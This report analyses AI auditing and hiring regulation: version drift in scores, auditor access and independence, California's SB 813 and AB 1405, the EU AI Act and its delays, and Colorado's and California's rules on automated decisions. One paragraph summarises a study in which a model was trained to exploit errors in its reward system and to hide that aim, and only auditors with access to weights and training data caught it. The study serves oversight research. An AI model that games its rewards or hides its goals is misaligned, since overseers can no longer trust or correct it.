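A score from one release of a model can be misleading about the next. On questions from BBQ, the Qwen family's accuracy rose from 41% to 65% with the second release, then fell to 43% with the third. Anyone who used the second release's score for the third would have overstated its accuracy by 22 points.

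The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the originals. The result may not hold for the large commercial models behind most products. It still supports Fan and colleagues' advice to attach every score to an exact model version and date, and to test again after each significant release. The hiring audits showed that a change to a product's prompt is also a reason to test again.

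### What each kind of access reveals

Most of the experiments on bias in hiring and in chatbots used only prompts. This method needs little cooperation from the developer, which protects the auditor's independence, but it limits what the auditor can find.

Audits can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one answer out of 10,000, an auditor who collects 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The auditor may also be testing a different model from the one customers use. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that providers may serve compressed versions of a model without saying so.

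Deeper access answers different questions.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How the model responds to chosen requests | Swapping names on CVs |
| Training data | Which examples may have taught a behaviour | Counting how often Olmo 3's safety data defends disabled people |
| Internals | Which signals affect an answer even when the model does not mention them | Finding and removing the direction that tracks race |
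| Company records | What the company tested, knew and approved | Tracing a waiver to the manager who signed it |

An experiment at Anthropic compared audits with different levels of access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that rated its answers, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and they differed in skill as well as access, but the training data in particular contained clues that were hard to get by talking to the model.

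Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, training data may contain personal information, and company records may hold trade secrets. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or computers, but this makes them more dependent on the company, which can then decide what they see, for how long, and what they may publish.

### Who pays auditors and who protects them

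Companies usually pay for their own audits, so they can choose an auditor with a lenient reputation, set a narrow question and decline to hire the same firm again. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) describes an audit of pymetrics, the vendor whose game-based screening appeared in the research on shared hiring algorithms. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues inspected the company's source code, which outsiders almost never get to do, and confirmed that the software checked its models against the four-fifths rule as the company claimed. But pymetrics paid for the work, some of its employees co-wrote the paper, and the audit did not examine whether the games identified people who would be good at the job.

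Independent researchers who take no money from developers risk losing their accounts or facing legal claims, because many developers' terms of use forbid the kind of probing an audit requires. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly. How much such a voluntary promise protects researchers depends on how the company defines good faith.

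### What California's SB 813 provides

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the requirements by January 1, 2028. It must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an auditor for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security.

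Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not if the payment depends on the result. The auditor must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. These criteria rule out a fee for a favourable verdict, but a company can still look for a sympathetic auditor because it chooses whom to hire.

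A company can also choose not to be audited, because SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the framework as voluntary. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission and included audits against an "advanced safety standard". Neither is in the final law.

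An audit gives a company some legal benefit. If someone sues over harm caused by its AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The public may learn little from the audit. Each designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require the report to include what the auditor found at any particular company. The auditor may also redact secrets from the report if it describes and justifies the redactions.

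Under the companion law, AB 1405, auditors must join a public register from January 2029 before they can sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can investigate them and remove them from the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final law does not include that restriction.

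AB 1405 bars an audit firm from punishing employees for whistleblowing. This helps if the firm's managers want to soften a report, but it does not help an independent researcher whose account a developer has closed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a "first step" towards more required audits. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but welcomed California's approach. The register may be more useful later than it is now, because a government that wants to make audits compulsory needs qualified auditors.

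### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside auditors also rely on employees to explain the company's records and tell them which ones to ask for. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

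The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

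Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect sensitive information, and an employee may share too much of it for a good reason. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need the messages to METR, OpenAI's policy at the time, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before. OpenAI controls most of that evidence. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions unless they have clear written permission. A contract between the developer and the evaluator could give that permission by naming the staff who may speak freely and the subjects they may discuss.

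## What legislators require and where the rules leave gaps

Developers largely decide what to put in a system card, and companies can ignore California's new audit scheme. Legislators can make disclosure and testing compulsory, but they first have to choose whether to regulate the model or the use. If they regulate the model, its developer must document and test it regardless of how people later use it. If they regulate the use, an employer that screens applicants has the same duties whether it relies on a language model or a simple score.

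Regulating only the model or only its use is not enough for a general-purpose model. Adding a paragraph about company culture to the prompt can change a hiring gap by several points, so a developer that tests the model without an employer's prompt cannot be sure how it will behave with one. The employer cannot see how the developer trained the model. The European Union regulates both the model and its use, while the new rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California concentrate on use.

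### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2, 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. Developers of models already on the EU market by that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

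Developers have further duties if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times the tokens of training text. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it gives

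6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵,

which is over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations and fall below it. Both models could rank job applicants, and the amount of computation does not indicate which would do so more fairly.

These duties do little about discrimination. Many large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that requires signatories to assess such models for four named risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Act deals with biased hiring mainly through its rules on how AI is used.

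### Who answers for a high-risk use

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and decisions on public benefits. Most duties fall on the "provider". For a hiring product built on a rented model, this is normally the product's vendor. The vendor must manage risks, examine its data for bias, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. It must also assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is being used.

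Those duties can pass to a company that never meant to take them on. Suppose a recruiter at a small firm pastes 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. On a plain reading, the small firm would have to write technical documentation for a system it cannot inspect. The original supplier must cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the supplier's terms of use can rule this out, and the firm would then have to meet its duties without that information.

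### The 2026 delay and the new rule on sensitive data

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before most of them began. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for listed uses such as recruitment move from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys, start on August 2, 2028.

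The deadlines for model developers did not change. From August 2025 to December 2027, the AI Act therefore requires developers to document their models but does not require vendors to check how their hiring products treat applicants. Privacy and discrimination law still apply.

According to Orrick, a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them until someone substantially modifies it, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch its hiring product in November 2027 and then describe every later change as minor. This is hard to police in products built on language models, because the model's developer can replace the model while the vendor's own software stays the same. Fan and colleagues measured shifts in test scores between releases, which is a strong argument for treating a new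 model as a substantial change.

The amendments also make it easier to look for bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, reasoning that their choices can also cause discrimination. An employer could now use applicants' ethnic origin to compare rejection rates if it has no other way to compare them. The conditions include first considering synthetic or less sensitive data, limiting access and deleting the data promptly, according to Orrick.

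The change removes an obstacle to running the test but does not require anyone to run it. It could make the most difference for disability and ethnic origin, which are special categories. Sex and age are not, so employers already had more freedom to check for the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found in all ten models they tested.

One amendment regulates both AI systems and their use. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not sell AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards, even if its maker advertised it for something else. The high-risk rules have no equivalent for a general chatbot that recruiters can be expected to use to rank CVs.

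### How Colorado changed its mind

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it, and they repeatedly deadlocked, according to National Law Review. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement on April 27. Polis signed a replacement on May 14.

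The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the requirements legislators dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and compulsory risk-management programmes. An employer no longer has to find out whether its tool discriminates, but it must tell people about the tool, explain a bad outcome, let them correct false data and offer a human review.

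The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. Its "developer" is whoever makes or sells the decision tool, usually the vendor. The vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. It must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time and keep version records for three years. Under a similar notice requirement, the bank in the earlier loan-assistant example would have been warned that the model had changed.

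However, the duty may not apply to the company that changed the model. It covers only technology that its maker marketed, configured, sold or licensed for such decisions, so the developer of a general model can avoid the duty by not offering the model for hiring or lending. Draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company that builds a product on another company's language model to obtain the developer's documents "to the extent possible" and pass them on. If the law did not require the developer to write any, the company has nothing to pass on.

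Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a court must divide fault between vendor and deployer according to each one's share. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for vendors whose customers use a tool in ways the vendor never intended. This prevents a large vendor from pushing the whole cost onto a small employer. But the law does not expand the cases where a claimant can recover the full loss from either company alone, so some people may have to pursue both.

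A lawsuit challenging Colorado's 2024 AI law was still running on October 8, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Much of the lawsuit may become pointless when that law ends, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that the case could delay the new law. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1. They were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26, little more than two months before companies would have to follow them.

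### A human reviewer as exemption, remedy or duty

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what counts as involvement. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the output,
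- review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Under these California rules, human review exempts an employer from any obligation to applicants if its recruiters meet all three conditions. In Colorado, human review is mainly something a rejected person can request afterwards, and in the EU it will be required for every high-risk system.

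California's approach gives employers a reason to add a reviewer, but not to find out whether the reviewer catches errors. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed a biased AI's hiring recommendations up to 90% of the time, yet they might have passed a test of knowledge and authority. The requirement to analyse other relevant information is harder to meet, because it should mean reading the CV as well as the score. To check this, an investigator would have to establish how long recruiters spent on each application and what they opened.

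Colorado's drafters tried to address reviewers who passively accept a tool's output by adding a presumption to the rules. The October 6 version, as described in Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, presumes that a tool influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this, for example with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A similar presumption in the August draft would cover a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

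Crenshaw, who wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that the presumption confuses agreement with influence. A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a recruiter decides on each applicant and only then looks at the tool's output. Recruiter and tool are each right about 90% of applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

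of applicants, so the employer would have to rebut the presumption for 82% of the decisions even though the tool influenced none of them.

But the employer is the party that can produce the evidence. A dated note of the recruiter's decision, made before the score appeared, should be enough. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. Agreement is also more informative over many decisions than over one. The independent recruiter would disagree with the tool on 18% of applicants, while one who always followed it would never disagree. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that a reviewer's ability to overrule the tool matters, not whether the reviewer routinely does so. That test would exclude the rate of disagreement, which is some of the best evidence of whether the review is real.

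### One rejected applicant under three sets of rules

Suppose an accountant with seven years' experience applies for a job. The employer uses a vendor's product built on a rented language model. The product misreads the dates on the CV, records two years' experience and gives the accountant a score of 61 out of 100. A recruiter glances at the ranked list and interviews the top ten candidates. The table assumes that the rules apply to the employer.

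| | EU, from December 2, 2027 | Colorado, from January 1, 2027 | California, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the employer uses a high-risk system | Notice that the employer uses such a tool, which can be a public posting | Detailed notice of how the tool works and of the applicant's rights |
| After the rejection | On request, an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Within 30 days, without asking, a description of the decision and the tool's role | On request, the output and how the employer used it |
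| Correcting the dates | Yes, under privacy law | Yes, but not the score itself | Probably, under a general privacy right |
| Human review | Yes, under privacy law, if the decision counts as solely automated | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" | An opt-out or appeal, with an exception for many hiring tools |
| Who can act on a breach | Regulators, and the applicant under privacy law | Attorney general only | State regulators |

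The applicant in Colorado would learn the most without having to ask. Under the August draft, the employer would have to give specific reasons, so "length of employment" would be acceptable but "internal standards" would not. The employer would also have to disclose the score if it was a principal reason for the rejection, and name any inference behind the decision. The accountant could then see that the employer had counted two years instead of seven.

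The draft also says that an employer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. This could be difficult with a language model, whose account of its own reasoning may leave out what changed its answer, as Karvonen and Marks found with race and gender. An employer that copied the model's explanation into its letter could unknowingly mislead the applicant. A better method is to change one fact and run the application again several times. If changing the experience to seven years raises the average score from 61 to 78, the dates were a principal reason.

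Correcting the dates may not get the accountant an interview. Colorado's law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction, so the accountant also has to ask for a review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the output. These requirements are close to what research on over-reliance would support. But the explanation can arrive 30 days after the rejection. By then someone else may have the job, and the employer could argue that a review is no longer commercially reasonable.

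Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The accountant could make the same argument about the ranked list, though the employer might reply that a recruiter made the decision.

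The applicant in California could have the least protection. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Colorado's law has no minimum size. An employer also need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant has no obvious way to check whether the tool discriminates unlawfully. California's employment regulations reach further, since they have applied discrimination law to tools that merely assist a human decision since October 2025.

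New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish selection rates by group for the tools it covers, but none of the three sets of rules does. The accountant can learn from an accurate letter that the dates were wrong, but not whether the product misreads older applicants' CVs more often. The rules also deal with each employer separately. If ten employers used the same product, the accountant could receive ten accurate letters, and no regulator would have to count how many people all ten had rejected.

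### Which uses of a chatbot escape

The accountant's employer bought a product for hiring. Many recruiters and applicants use a general chatbot instead, and the definitions treat their uses very differently.

| Use of a general chatbot | EU high-risk rules | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter has it rank CVs and follows the ranking | Covered, and the employer takes on the provider's duties | Probably covered for the employer, not the developer | Covered |
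| A recruiter reads its summaries, checks the CVs and decides | May escape as preparatory work | Probably escapes | Escapes |
| An applicant asks it for career advice or help with a letter | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

Colorado's law excludes a chatbot that gives people information or recommendations if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for a consequential decision and its terms forbid that use. In the first row, the recruiter intends to use the chatbot for such a decision, so the exclusion should not apply to the employer. The developer can still rely on never having offered the chatbot for hiring.

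Summaries are a harder case than scores. Colorado's law also excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review, and the EU's rules exempt some preparatory tasks unless the system profiles people. But a summary that omits a professional licence can keep someone from getting an interview, just as a low score can. The risk is greatest when the recruiter does not open the CV, and summaries are used to save recruiters from doing so. California's test handles this better in principle, because a recruiter who reads only the summary has not analysed the other relevant information.

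In the last row, nobody makes a decision about the applicant. If the chatbot writes a weaker letter for someone whose English is less fluent, or steers an autistic user away from a demanding job, none of the three definitions applies. Most of the differences researchers have measured in how chatbots serve different users fall into this gap. The EU does require chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026 despite the other delays.

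Colorado has passed a separate law for chatbots, HB 26-1263, which also takes effect on January 1. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is AI, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for responding to suicidal users. They also must not present the chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's. These duties address several of the harms alleged in lawsuits against developers, but they do not require equally good answers for different groups of users.

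### The arguments over Colorado's law

CBS News reported that Colorado's replacement law had broad bipartisan support. Part of the case for it is that an investigator can easily check whether a letter arrived within 30 days, whereas companies dispute what counts as algorithmic discrimination and the tests for it can conflict. The letters could also make discrimination law more useful, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, and this law lets them learn the tool's name, version and maker.

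Privacy and consumer groups say the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. The exclusions for summaries and the qualification "commercially reasonable" give that view some support. Employers also initially decide for themselves whether their tools materially influence decisions. The same kind of self-assessment left outsiders unable to judge compliance with New York City's law.

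Enforcement is another weakness. Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review rights. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take less than half of one employee's time. With so few staff, the department will probably depend on complaints, as New York City did.

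Business groups object mostly to cost and timing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and others asked for more time to prepare. Crenshaw wants at least 12 months after the final rules appear, because the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind later decisions. The complaint is fair, since the rules are still in draft so close to their starting date.

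Crenshaw also opposes requirements to name every source of an applicant's data and to disclose final scores on request, since people could use the scores to infer how a model works. One applicant's score reveals little about a language model, so this objection is stronger for fraud detection, where criminals can submit many variations and study the results. Knowing the sources matters more to applicants, because a person who learns only that a false record came from a "data broker" does not know which company to ask for a correction.

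### Federal opposition

The US federal government has set a standard for the AI it buys and has tried to stop states from setting their own standards. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its system prompt and test results. If it breaks the terms, it may have to pay for removing its model.

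The order works through government contracts rather than by regulating models or their use directly. It does not bind private employers, though a developer may find it easier to sell everyone the version it built for the government. The order cites image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which is a clear factual failure. Bias is harder to judge on disputed questions because researchers who measure political slant disagree about what counts as neutral. An agency could therefore reject one model for bias and accept another that would fail under a different, equally defensible measure.

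Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to bar states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous. In the order, he singled out Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results.

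This argument has some force when the facts differ between groups and a law requires equal outcomes. It does not apply to a hiring tool that ranks one of two otherwise identical CVs higher because of the name, where removing the bias makes the result more accurate. It also has little bearing on SB 26-189, which requires employers to explain decisions but does not mandate any particular output.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, reported in June that no federal law overrode the states' rules, although the White House had proposed legislation in March. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still listed the Colorado and California rules as taking effect on January 1. Supporters of a single national rule point out that a vendor selling in every state could face 50 definitions of an automated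 decision. This is a real problem, since Colorado's and California's rules already differ. But if Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, the rejected accountant would lose the notice and the explanation.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan promotes AI and intervenes only when problems appear. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, creates a national strategy under the prime minister and expects companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can issue guidance, but the Act imposes no fines and does not list high-risk uses. Existing laws on privacy, employment and consumer protection still apply.

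This avoids the problem that delayed the EU's rules, because companies don't need to wait for technical standards to know how to comply. The government can also respond to a new use without deciding whether it fits a definition written years earlier. But the approach depends on companies caring about official guidance and their reputations, and on harm being discovered. An investigation could embarrass a vendor whose hiring product discriminated, but the Act gives a rejected applicant in Tokyo no right to learn that the product scored them.
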